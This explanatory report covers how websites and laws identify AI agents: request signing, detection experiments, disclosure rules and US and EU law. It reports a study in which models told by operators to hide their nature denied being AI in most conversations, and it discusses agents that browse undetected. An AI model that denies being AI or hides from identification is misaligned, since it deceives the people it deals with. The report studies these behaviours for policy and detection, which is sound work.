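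The reply to critics is that the standard itself doesn't need a gatekeeper, because any operator can publish a key on its own domain without asking permission and any website can check the signature with free software. Meunier and Major also leave out any way for websites to share their assessments of an agent with each other.

That answers the objection to Web Bot Auth, but not the objection to the lists that companies build on top of it. A small railway will probably keep whatever settings its security provider recommends. Cloudflare argues that sites need to know a visitor's intent and behaviour more than whether it is human. A provider that sees traffic to thousands of sites can judge behaviour much better than one railway can from its own logs, which makes the provider's advice valuable but also gives it power.

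Better privacy can make this problem worse. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises Cloudflare's argument that a system for limiting requests cannot be decentralised, anonymous and accountable all at once. If Ana stays anonymous and the railway still needs to stop abuse, a central issuer has to supply the tokens and enforce the limits, and that issuer can refuse people. The railway can avoid a central issuer by asking Ana who she is, but she would lose her anonymity.

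A provider can at least tell the railway separately whether Farefinch's signature is valid and whether it recommends letting the agent in. It could also publish its criteria and, if it removes Farefinch from a list, give Farefinch its reasons and a way to appeal. Farefinch would still depend on the provider's opinion, but it could dispute specific reasons, and a railway that disagreed with the provider could let the agent in anyway.

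### Who should sign when the developer and the operator are different companies?

Farefinch's harness sends the agent's requests from Farefinch's server, so the model's developer would be a poor choice to sign them, even though websites have heard of OpenAI and not of Farefinch. The developer could inspect each request before signing it, but that would slow the agent down and show the developer every page the agent opened and every form it filled in. If the developer signed without inspecting the requests, it would be vouching for something it had not seen.

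Lending Farefinch the developer's own private key would be worse. Meunier and Major advise against sharing one key among unrelated agents. The railway could no longer tell Farefinch from any other company that used the same model, and might block them all if one caused trouble.

Farefinch should therefore sign, under a domain it controls. It chose the tools, wrote the standing instructions and can switch the agent off, so it is the right company to receive a complaint. It can also keep the same signature if it moves from GPT to Claude, because the railway's relationship is with Farefinch, not the model.

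Many operators also rent their browsers. If Browserbase signs for Farefinch, the railway learns only that the request came from a Browserbase customer. Browserbase compares its signature to a passport and promises to "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but a signature can't show intentions. The railway would do better with two signatures, which Web Bot Auth permits. Farefinch signs the request first, and Browserbase then signs it again, covering Farefinch's signature and everything Farefinch signed. The railway checks each signature separately and can block Farefinch without blocking Browserbase's other customers. The second signature shows that Browserbase passed on a request carrying Farefinch's signature, but not that Farefinch had authorised Browserbase to act for it.

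A developer that hosts the browser, as OpenAI does for its own agent, should sign for the same reason Browserbase should. If it also lets other companies run their agents in that browser, it should ask them to add their own signatures.

For agents it doesn't host, the developer can require operators to sign. It could also include the signing code in the toolkits it gives to builders, and publish the addresses under which its own agents sign. If websites ever need to know which model is inside an agent, only the developer can vouch for it. It could give Farefinch a signed statement to pass on to the railway, naming the model that answered and the time. But the railway would have no proof that the click it received came from that answer, because Farefinch's harness sits between the two.

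## What can be detected when an agent does not identify itself?

Signing requests is voluntary. If Farefinch doesn't sign, the railway has to rely on detection signals, which are traces that let an outsider infer that an agent is at work. Developers use similar evidence to classify the clients of their own models, but the railway has less of it because it doesn't see login tokens or prompts.

### What a website can observe

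Every request comes from a network address, which may belong to a data centre or a home connection. Before any page loads, the visitor's software also sets up an encrypted connection, and the encryption methods it offers vary by program. A website can see the address and these methods, but they are weak evidence of whether the visitor is an AI agent. For example, a data-centre address could belong to an employee on a company VPN.

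Once a page loads, a script can read the browser's characteristics, such as screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. *FP-Agent* found that ChatGPT Agent always reported 13 cores and a single font, an odd combination for a home computer.

The script can also record timing and navigation. People in the same experiment moved the mouse in continuous tracks, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the button. Several agents pasted text or filled in a whole field at once, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. Behaviour is the most informative of these signals, but collecting it means recording the mouse and keyboard activity of every visitor, including people.

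### What recent experiments found

Five experiments published between May and October 2026 tested how well these signals work. In each one, researchers trained software on visits whose origin they knew, then had it sort other visits. *FP-Agent* had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post on a forum. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) compared six agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix et al., 2026) collected 1,383 visits from six agents, older automation tools and the researchers' own manual browsing. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) recorded 720 visits to a test shop by people, agents and simple bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab et al., 2026) used 1,025 sessions in which Claude drove a browser, simulated bot data, and public recordings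 of people solving CAPTCHAs.

The table gives the best result from each. F1 is a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

| Experiment | Agents and people | Best result on familiar agents | People mistaken for software | Agents not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FP-Agent* | 7 agents, 56 students | F1 of 1.00 | None in about 110 test sessions | No test |
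| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 30 people | 100% accuracy | None in 30 sessions | No test |
| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, manual browsing on two machines | 99.3% accuracy | Almost none | No test |
| Xu and Li | 3 agents, 12 people | 100% accuracy | None in 24 test visits | No test |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Claude with one automation tool, public recordings of people | All agent sessions caught | 0.7% to 1.5% of sessions | Three of four detectors took 30% to 39% of agent sessions for human |

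These high scores come from small, controlled tests in which the software had usually seen the same agents before. They also depend on combining signals. Fayolle and colleagues' software identified the source of a visit 60% of the time from the network address alone, 45% from encryption settings and 93% from browser characteristics. Kang and colleagues found that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost identical at the network level, and that only their behaviour on the page separated them reliably.

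Detectors can perform much worse on tasks they were not trained on. *FP-Agent* trained a detector on shopping and forum visits, then tested it on flight bookings. When the detector used behaviour alone, its F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.63. Adding browser characteristics raised the score to 0.97, but the agents had run on the same few systems in every task, so a railway that bought a detector trained on online shops might get worse results.

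Choudhary and colleagues come closest to testing detectors on unfamiliar agents. They trained four detectors to separate people from bots, then ran them on Claude's sessions. One detector caught every session, which they attribute to coincidental features such as missing scroll events. The other three classified roughly a third as human. After retraining with examples of agents, the new detectors missed none. Detectors therefore seem to learn quickly from examples, but a website may not have any when a new agent launches. The study also covered only one model driving one automation tool.

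Even a correct detection may not reveal much about the model. Choudhary and colleagues traced their signal to the automation tool that moved the pointer and pressed the keys, not to Claude's reasoning. In Xu and Li's experiment, agents and simple bots that used the same tool had identical connection fingerprints, and every classification error was between a bot and an agent. A website may therefore learn that software is clicking, but not whether an AI model chose the clicks or whose model it was. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) addresses the harder problem of telling models apart when they all run in the same harness.

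Xu and Li also asked visitors to prove they were agents by answering reading-comprehension questions about reports of roughly 600 to 1,100 words. Eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. A site that welcomes agents could use such questions to keep out simple scripts, though the agent would use about 1,650 tokens each time. The questions would not help the railway separate agents from people, because people can answer them too.

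### Why an accurate detector can still block many people

Suppose the railway's website receives 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them from undeclared agents. The railway buys a detector that catches every agent and wrongly flags 1% of human visits, which is within the range that Choudhary and colleagues measured. The detector classifies about 99% of visits correctly, but the railway blocks 990 human visits along with the 1,000 agent visits, so almost half of the visits it blocks are from people.

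The general formula is:

share of blocks that hit people = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + db]

Here b is the share of visits that come from agents, f is the share of people wrongly flagged, and d is the share of agents caught. If agents made 20% of the visits, only about 4% of the blocks would be mistakes, but the railway would still turn away 800 people a day.

If agents make 1% of visits, the railway could wrongly flag no more than about one human visit in 2,000 if fewer than one in 20 of its blocks are to hit a person. None of the experiments comes close to showing an error rate that low. When a test finds no errors in n human visits, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Xu and Li's 24 error-free visits are therefore consistent with an error rate of about 12%, and perhaps more, because only four people made them. Showing a rate no higher than one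 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 human visits without an error.

Those visits would also have to come from a wide range of people. The participants in *FP-Agent* were all undergraduates. Someone who navigates by keyboard because of a disability doesn't move the mouse, and someone with a password manager fills in fields instantly. Both could look like agents to a detector trained only on students' visits. Asking flagged visitors for an extra confirmation would do less harm than blocking them, and the railway could count how many of them turn out to be customers.

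### Agents in the user's own browser

An agent in Ana's everyday browser uses her home connection and logged-in session, so most of the signals a website receives describe Ana. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, points out that even the device signals may be the same as if the customer had visited the site themselves.

Fayolle and colleagues could identify every cloud agent they tested from its network address and encryption settings together. Local agents were hard to tell apart from one another and from ordinary browsing unless the researchers also used browser characteristics. The researchers did their manual browsing on the same two machines that ran the local agents, which made the comparison fair in that respect, but two Linux laptops cannot represent the variety among a railway's customers.

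Behaviour might still reveal a local agent, but detection is harder when Ana and her agent share a visit. She might log in and choose a train herself, then let the agent fill in the passenger form. A detector that labels this whole visit "human" or "agent" will be partly wrong, and one that judges each minute separately has less evidence for each decision. In *FP-Agent*, accuracy levelled off only after about a minute of activity, even with browser characteristics included.

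Even a perfect detector would not show whether Ana had authorised the purchase. Loosemore advises organisations to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a person is clicking, and to put limits on important actions. The railway could ask Ana to confirm on her phone before it charges a stored card, send her a receipt and give her a short time to cancel. These measures work whether or not the railway has detected the agent, and also protect customers whose accounts have been stolen.

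### Marks in code and media

A coding agent can leave a record of its involvement by adding a line that names the tool as a co-author to the commit message, the note that programmers save with each change. Anyone who reads the project's history can see the line without special software. But a person could add or remove it, so a missing line doesn't show that a human wrote the code.

Images, audio and text can carry machine-readable marks, which the EU AI Act's labelling rules address. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) describes two main types. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern within the content that software can recognise. Signed metadata, as in the C2PA standard, is attached to a file and records its origin. Someone has to check these marks and explain the result, and many users don't know that the tools exist.

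Such marks identify the source of content, not who acted. If Ana asks a chatbot to write a complaint and pastes it into the railway's form herself, a watermark could correctly show that AI wrote it, although no agent visited the site. When her agent books a ticket, it leaves only her name, a date and some clicks, so there is nothing to watermark. Marks are more useful to a software project deciding how closely to review a change, or to a newspaper checking a photograph.

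### Asking the model whether it is AI

Suppose Ana's agent phones the railway about a refund. The clerk can't inspect browser characteristics, but she can ask whether she is speaking to a human. Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposed in March 2026 that models should always answer that question truthfully. Their rule covers only direct questions about being human or AI, so a model playing a starship captain could stay in character until someone sincerely asked whether it was human or AI.

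This approach is attractive because the answer comes from the model. An operator designs the app and writes the recorded greeting, so it can leave out an "AI assistant" label, and a phone call has no screen to show one. The operator has much less control over how the developer trained the model. If that training is strong enough, the clerk should get the same honest answer through any app, phone line or access channel.

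To find out whether models already behave this way, Gausen and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, 20 versions of the question. They combined each version with 35 sets of operator instructions and repeated every combination ten times, for 7,000 text conversations per model. Some instructions only told the model to be a helpful assistant. Others gave it a human persona, told it to stay in character, or told it never to say that it was AI. Two of the models also answered spoken questions in six synthetic voices, for 42,000 cases per model. GPT-4o graded the answers and counted evasive ones as failures. Its grades matched those of human graders on 198 of 200 sampled answers.

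Gausen and colleagues found that most models set up as plain assistants admitted to being AI almost every time they were asked, although EVI, from the voice company Hume, admitted it much less often. A simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, cut the rate to below 50% in most of the text models. When the operator told them not to admit to being AI, all six admitted it in fewer than 1.5% of text conversations. Adding an instruction to disclose when asked, which was tested on two models, left the rate below 25% when the operator also told them not to admit it.

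So a model can still disclose what it is when an agent carries no label, but in these tests one sentence from the operator was enough to stop it. To change that, developers would have to train models to put disclosure above an operator's instructions, as they already try to do with some safety rules. Gausen and colleagues suggest rewarding honest answers during training and training models on prompts designed to suppress those answers. Several of the models they tested are now old, so current ones may do better or worse. The test code is public, so developers could run it on each new model and publish the results.

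Asking whether a customer is human works better in conversation than on the web. Booking forms don't normally include the question, and if one did, Farefinch's harness could fill in the answer without calling the model. Even on the telephone, the method works only if the clerk thinks to ask.

### What developers could supply

**Documented behaviour.** Developers could describe how their own agents normally connect, type, scroll and respond to a CAPTCHA, and announce changes. *FP-Agent* reports that ChatGPT Agent's browser characteristics changed during testing, probably because OpenAI had updated the agent. A site that relied on the old characteristics might have missed the new version. Sample visits would be even more useful, because Choudhary and colleagues' detectors improved a lot once they had examples. But most of these traits in Farefinch's agent come from the harness and the automation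 tool. The developer can document the toolkits it gives to builders, but only Farefinch can document the rest.

The railway needs a contact at the developer who accepts reports about any agent that might be using the developer's models, including agents that other companies run. The railway would send the time, the network address and a description of what happened, and receive a reference number and a reply by a stated date. The developer may be able to trace the operator without reading any prompts, by matching the network address to its own records. If Farefinch runs its harness and its browser on the same server, the railway and the developer both see that server's address, and the developer can forward the complaint to Farefinch. This won't work if Farefinch rents its browsers elsewhere, or if its requests reach the model through a cloud reseller that keeps the logs. If Ana runs the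 agent at home, the address belongs to a private household, so the developer should contact her itself and not give the railway her name.

Developers could also run a confirmation service that tells a website whether a particular action came from their model. For example, the railway could print a random reference number on each booking page. When an agent opens the page, it sends the number to the developer as part of the prompt. If the railway later suspects that a model misread the form, it could send the number to the developer, which would search its logs and answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

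To do this, the developer needs a record of the pages its models read and the actions they proposed, with the time, account and model version. A record of the page alone isn't enough, because Ana might have pasted the page into a chat window to ask about it. The developer also has to keep the record long enough for people to notice mistakes. Anthropic's 30-day limit for Fable 5 data from Bedrock would be too short for a traveller who books two months ahead and notices the wrong date only on the day of the journey.

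A "yes" from the developer would show that its model proposed the booking, but not that the harness carried it out faithfully. A "no" would be much weaker evidence, because the agent might run on another developer's model or on an open model on somebody's own computer. For most models on Bedrock, the developer has no logs to search and could only answer that it cannot tell.

A full log of what agents read would pose a considerable privacy risk. It would contain Ana's travel plans and perhaps parts of her inbox, and the developer would have to keep it searchable in case a website operator asked about a visit. Thieves could try to steal the log, and courts could order the developer to hand it over. The developer could instead delete the pages and keep only a keyed hash of each reference number, together with the time, account, model version and type of action. But it would still have a list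 of the websites that each customer's agent had visited.

The developer should also limit access to the service. Otherwise an employer could use it to check whether a job applicant had used AI, or a suspicious partner could look for somebody's bookings. The developer should answer only the website that issued the reference number, confirm only the model's involvement, and keep a record of who asked.

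Even with those limits, logging every agent's browsing to settle a few disputes is hard to justify. A developer could start by logging only purchases and other actions that are difficult to undo, and only for operators who opt in and tell their users. For an ordinary complaint about Farefinch, the abuse contact would usually be enough, because Farefinch already logs what its agent does.

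## What do the laws now in force require?

The statutes that come closest to requiring answers to Farefinch's and the railway's questions are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. American law also forbids companies to mislead their customers. Together these laws entitle Farefinch to a fair description of the model but to very little information about the terms of access. They give the railway almost nothing unless the agent talks to one of its staff.

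### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties started on different dates, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, changed some of them in July 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as agents that screen job applicants, but, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out, it did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

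Article 53 requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them for the companies that build on them. It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to mark AI-generated content. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking content, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). All of Article 50 now applies.

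A train from Leeds to Edinburgh never enters the EU, so suppose instead that Ana has moved to Dublin, Farefinch sells its app in Ireland, and she wants a train to Cork.

### What must a developer tell Farefinch?

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer must keep its documentation for builders up to date, and the documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the methods of distribution, and how the model works with outside software.

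Two of these items concern access. Farefinch should be able to learn from the methods of distribution whether it can buy the model through an API or a cloud reseller, and from the acceptable use policy what its agent may not do. A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail, and its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can record all the items on a standard form. According to the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers should give builders the items meant for them without being asked, whereas regulators have to request theirs. The software vendor Dastra's copy of the form includes a field for how builders get access, "such as through terms of service".

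A developer could fill in that field with one line about its API and a link to its commercial terms. An OpenClaw user couldn't learn from that entry whether her monthly plan covers the agent. Annex XII's items on access don't include prices, usage limits, notice of new terms, reasons for blocking a key or the advantages a developer gives its own agent. Article 53 is about understanding a model well enough to build on it safely, but a company with that understanding can still lose access to the model overnight.

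The Code is more useful for finding out which model Farefinch is getting. Under AGORA's text of the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories update their documentation when they update a model and keep the old versions for ten years after the model's release. Farefinch is entitled only to the latest version of the documentation, so it could not use the old ones to work out what changed in October.

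Farefinch can ask for more, though. Signatories promise to give builders further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their product, and must answer within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. Farefinch could ask whether the weights behind `gpt-6-astra` can change while the name stays the same, and which model answers when a safety filter is triggered. A signatory would have trouble arguing that these facts are irrelevant to a company whose agent spends customers' money. It could still withhold trade secrets, and 14 days is a long time for a company whose product has stopped working. Only companies that intend to build the model into their own systems have the right to ask, so the railway doesn't qualify, and Ana probably wouldn't either if she ran OpenClaw at home.

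Article 53 would probably not have prevented the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed the limit in its system card, and neither Article 53 nor the Code requires developers to flag each weakened answer. A developer that told no builder about such a limit would probably break Article 53, since a deliberate weakening of some answers is surely a limitation of the model.

### What must an agent tell the people it deals with?

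Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious or the law authorises the system for criminal investigations. The provider is the company that offers the system under its own name, so Farefinch is the provider of its travel agent, and OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT Agent.

The developer of the model inside Farefinch's agent has no such duty. The European Commission accepts in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that Article 50 "does not explicitly apply" to general-purpose models, and only encourages their developers to build in features that help companies like Farefinch comply. It adds that, where appropriate, such features may form part of a developer's safety measures for models that pose a "systemic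 risk", a category with extra safety duties. The Commission has also said that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in placing it in that category. Regulators might therefore eventually ask a developer about agents, but this does not give the railway a right to an answer.

These guidelines are the best evidence of how regulators will treat agents, although they don't bind the courts. The Commission approved the text on 20 July. According to its cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions and described the guidelines as adopted, so they presumably apply now.

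The European Commission wants agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI, so a court could enforce that much and decline to make the agent name anyone. It is also unclear who the "person" is. Ana is the natural candidate because she gave the instruction, but then the railway would learn her name, which it needs for the ticket anyway, and not the name of the company that runs the agent.

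Suppose the agent emails the railway's customer service about a refund. Before the guidelines came out, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argued that the recipient is an affected person who may not know that AI is involved, and that the duty extends to her. The Commission evidently agrees, since one of its examples of good disclosure is an agent's email with an AI label at the top.

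Nannini and colleagues argued that the duty covers everyone whose rights or interests the agent affects, including a person whose account it changes through an API. The Commission's reading is narrower and requires a direct interaction in which information or actions can pass both ways between the person and the system. The clerk who can reply to the agent's email meets that test. A passenger who loses a seat because the agent changed a shared booking probably doesn't, even though the change may matter more to him than the email does to the clerk.

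The duty to disclose also depends on what Ana does before the email goes out. If the agent drafts it and she properly reviews and sends it herself, she is the one writing to the railway, and the duty doesn't apply. If the agent sends it and she only had the chance to check it, the Commission still expects disclosure.

On a phone call, the agent should say at the start that it is AI. The Commission also expects providers to ensure that it discloses this whenever someone asks what it is. Gausen and colleagues found that a one-sentence instruction from an operator could stop every model they tested from saying it was AI. Under the guidelines, an operator that sold an agent with such an instruction in the EU would be breaking the rule, but the model's developer would not, because the duty lies with the agent's provider.

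### Does Article 50 protect a website or another agent?

Most of the time, Ana's agent deals only with the railway's software. Article 50(1) protects "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, so it covers neither the railway company, which is a legal person, nor its booking system. The European Commission expressly leaves out background calls between AI systems, including agents, when their outputs aren't meant to reach a human. If the railway used its own agent to sell tickets, the two agents could agree on a fare without either disclosing anything.

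The marking rule in Article 50(2) doesn't fill the gap. It covers synthetic text, images, audio and video that people can perceive, and the Commission gives "a web request or browser action" as an example of something that needs no mark. Source code is also exempt, so the rule doesn't require a coding agent to sign its commits. If the agent writes a long complaint to the railway, Farefinch must ensure that the text carries a machine-readable mark, and it may rely on marking that the model's developer has built in. Ana's name and travel date in a booking form are too short to need a mark.

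When Farefinch's agent reaches a clerk in a live chat, the duty is to inform the clerk, which one sentence at the start would do. Farefinch could comply fully while its agent presented itself as Chrome on every page before that. A cautious operator might still identify its agent everywhere, because it can't foresee every ​case in which the agent will meet a person. A booking site can move a visitor to a live chat without warning, and a clerk may read whatever the agent types into a "special requests" box. When a provider can't predict whether its agent will meet a person, the Commission wants the agent to disclose itself wherever such a meeting is "reasonably likely", including when the person represents a company.

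Signing the agent's requests wouldn't satisfy Article 50(1) either, because the Commission considers machine-readable marks that people can't see insufficient on their own. EU law requires a label for people but not a signature for websites. The Commission mentions verifiable credentials as one way for an agent to disclose its identity, and suggests that the EU's planned digital wallets for people and businesses could hold them. If operators adopted such credentials to inform people, websites could presumably check them too, but the guidelines don't require this.

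It is less clear whether OpenClaw's maintainers have the same duty as Farefinch. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so the provider of an open-source agent has that duty. But the Commission exempts open-source components that aren't AI systems in themselves, and the maintainers could argue that a harness without a model is such a component. Against that, people install OpenClaw to have a working agent, and they need only add a key or a login. If the maintainers won this argument, it would be hard to find anyone with the duty when Ana runs OpenClaw at home, because the developer offers only the model and Ana doesn't offer the system to anyone.

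### Who enforces the European rules?

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two. If Farefinch had an annual turnover of €2 million, it could be fined at most €60,000, while a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for its own agent.

The Commission's AI Office supervises agents whose provider also made the model, such as ChatGPT Agent. National authorities generally supervise agents built on another company's model, such as Farefinch's. Any person or business with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain. The railway could report Farefinch if its agent kept phoning railway staff without saying that it was AI, but the railway would first have to find out that the calls came from Farefinch.

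### What does California's SB 53 add?

California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risks, such as a large cyberattack or a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer does not have to report on a model below that threshold, however many agents run on it.

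Before or when it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially changed version of one, the developer must publish a transparency report. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the report contains:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
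- any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. A developer can put all of this in a system card, as most large developers already do.

The items on intended uses and restrictions come closest to covering agent access. A developer that means its model to run agents should say so under intended uses. Bans on using the model for cyberattacks or using its answers to train a competing model are plainly restrictions on its use. Anthropic's rule that subscribers may not use their plan's login in outside harnesses is a less clear case. A builder could argue that this is a condition on using the model. Anthropic could reply that it is a condition on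 one kind of account, because the same person may do the same work with an API key. Anthropic's argument seems stronger, since the law refers to restrictions on the model, not to prices or accounts.

Even if the builder won, the report would come at the wrong time. A developer must report when it releases or substantially changes a model, but Anthropic's disputes with OpenClaw users in 2026 were about changes of terms. A developer could publish an accurate report in March, ban half its customers' harnesses in April, and not have to report again until its next release. The law largely lets the developer describe how it decides that a change to a model is substantial, so an unannounced update to the model behind an alias might not trigger a report either.

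SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework. A developer that lied about which model answers a request would break this rule only if the lie related to one of those subjects. The contact requirement is broader, so a railway employee could use the contact to report a misbehaving agent, although the law doesn't require the developer to reply.

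### New York's RAISE Act and the question of federal pre-emption

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains.

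Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the amended law and SB 53 require identical transparency reports. New York will therefore require the same seven items from January, with the same gaps.

The main difference is that the Act puts a new AI office within New York's Department of Financial Services in charge. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make and enforce rules as broad. Large developers will have to file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs. In January, a summary of an amending bill on BillTrack50 listed penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A regulator with its own staff and rule-making power could require more detailed disclosure than a statute does. It is doubtful that the regulator could ask about subscription logins, because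 the law is about catastrophic risk.

The federal government opposes much of this state legislation. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to override it by statute, or a court would have to strike it down. The order evidently did not deter New York's lawmakers, who completed their amendments more than three months later. But developers have some reason to wait before building elaborate systems to comply with state law.

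### When is a misleading description illegal in the United States?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older and more general rule, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and concerns something that would affect their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has often acted for small businesses as well as private consumers, so an American company like Farefinch could benefit.

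A reseller that sells "GPT-5" but serves a small open model is an easy case, because the claim is false and customers choose a service largely by the model it offers. Two of the services that Zhang and colleagues tested appeared to do this.

For developers, much depends on what they have promised. If OpenAI replaced the weights behind a snapshot and kept the name, its promise of a fixed version would be false, and builders rely on that promise. An alias carries no such promise. Routing falls between the two. When a customer selects one model from a menu and another answers, the menu has arguably misled her. A sentence deep in a long technical document may not cure that, because the FTC judges the overall impression a customer receives. A visible notice when the switch happens would remove most of the problem. Anthropic's 2025 bugs would be hard to call deceptive while the company didn't know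 about them, but it would be easier to call the company deceptive if it kept advertising normal quality after finding them.

The same reasoning applies to terms of access. In 2014, the FTC sued AT&T for selling "unlimited" data plans and then sharply slowing the connections of customers who used a lot of data. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019. A developer would face a similar complaint if it advertised a plan for running agents all day and then quietly slowed down customers who did so. Anthropic does at least warn customers that there is a limit, with the phrase "ordinary, individual usage."

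This law has a weakness as a source of disclosure, because a company can usually avoid deceiving people by saying less. The FTC can hold a developer to every sentence of the detailed rules it publishes for agents, but it has little basis for a case if the developer publishes no rules and makes no promise about snapshots. The law also does little for the railway, which buys nothing from the developer and has received no promise from it.

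In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The reported subjects do not include model substitution or the treatment of outside agents, though the privacy questions could extend to what developers do with agents' prompts. The FTC has not announced any finding against either company.

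EU consumer law has similar rules. The European Commission notes that sellers must not mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics, and that the AI in a service may be a characteristic they must disclose before the sale. These rules protect Ana when she signs up for Farefinch's app, but not Farefinch when it buys access to a model, because Farefinch is a business.

### Which disclosures do these laws cover?

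In the table, "partly" means that a law covers only some cases or some of the information. For American deception law, it means that a company's silence could make its earlier statements misleading. The table leaves out pending bills, computer-access law and the rules for online platforms.

| Disclosure | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53, and RAISE Act from January 2027 | US deception law |
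|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and limitations of the model | Required, to builders | Partly: intended uses and risk summaries | Partly |
| Which agents may use which access channel | Partly: distribution methods and use policy | Partly: general restrictions, at release | Partly |
| Prices and usage limits | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Advance notice of new terms | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reasons for a block, and an appeal | Absent | Absent | Absent |
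| Advantages for the developer's own agent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Exact snapshot in each response | Absent | Absent | Partly |
| Notice that another model has answered | Partly: as a general limitation, not for each answer | Absent | Partly |
| Updated documentation when the model changes | Required, to builders | Partly: substantial changes only | Absent |
| Telling a person that she is dealing with AI | Required of the agent's provider | Absent | Absent |
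| Telling a person whom the agent acts for | Partly: in non-binding guidelines | Absent | Absent |
| Machine-readable marks on generated content | Required of the agent's provider, with exceptions | Absent | Absent |
| Identifying the agent or its operator to a website or another agent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| A contact at the developer | Partly: for builders and the AI Office | Required, with no duty to reply | Absent |

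## What do the Amazon v. Perplexity ruling and the new bills change?

Current statutes give the railway almost no right to know that an agent is using its site. In 2026, an American appeals court considered whether a website can use anti-hacking law to keep out an agent that doesn't identify itself. Members of Congress also proposed bills that would require agents to identify themselves, or require large platforms to let agents in. The case and the bills are American, so suppose for now that Ana lives in California, Farefinch sells its app there, and she wants a train from Los Angeles to San Diego.

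### Amazon's objection to Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Assistant, the agent inside Perplexity's Comet browser. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how Comet logs in to customers' Amazon accounts, views products and starts purchases. Amazon complained that the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms of service, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

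Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and on a similar California law. Under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. None of these elements requires an agent to identify itself, so the Assistant's failure to do so could help Amazon only as evidence that the access was unauthorised.

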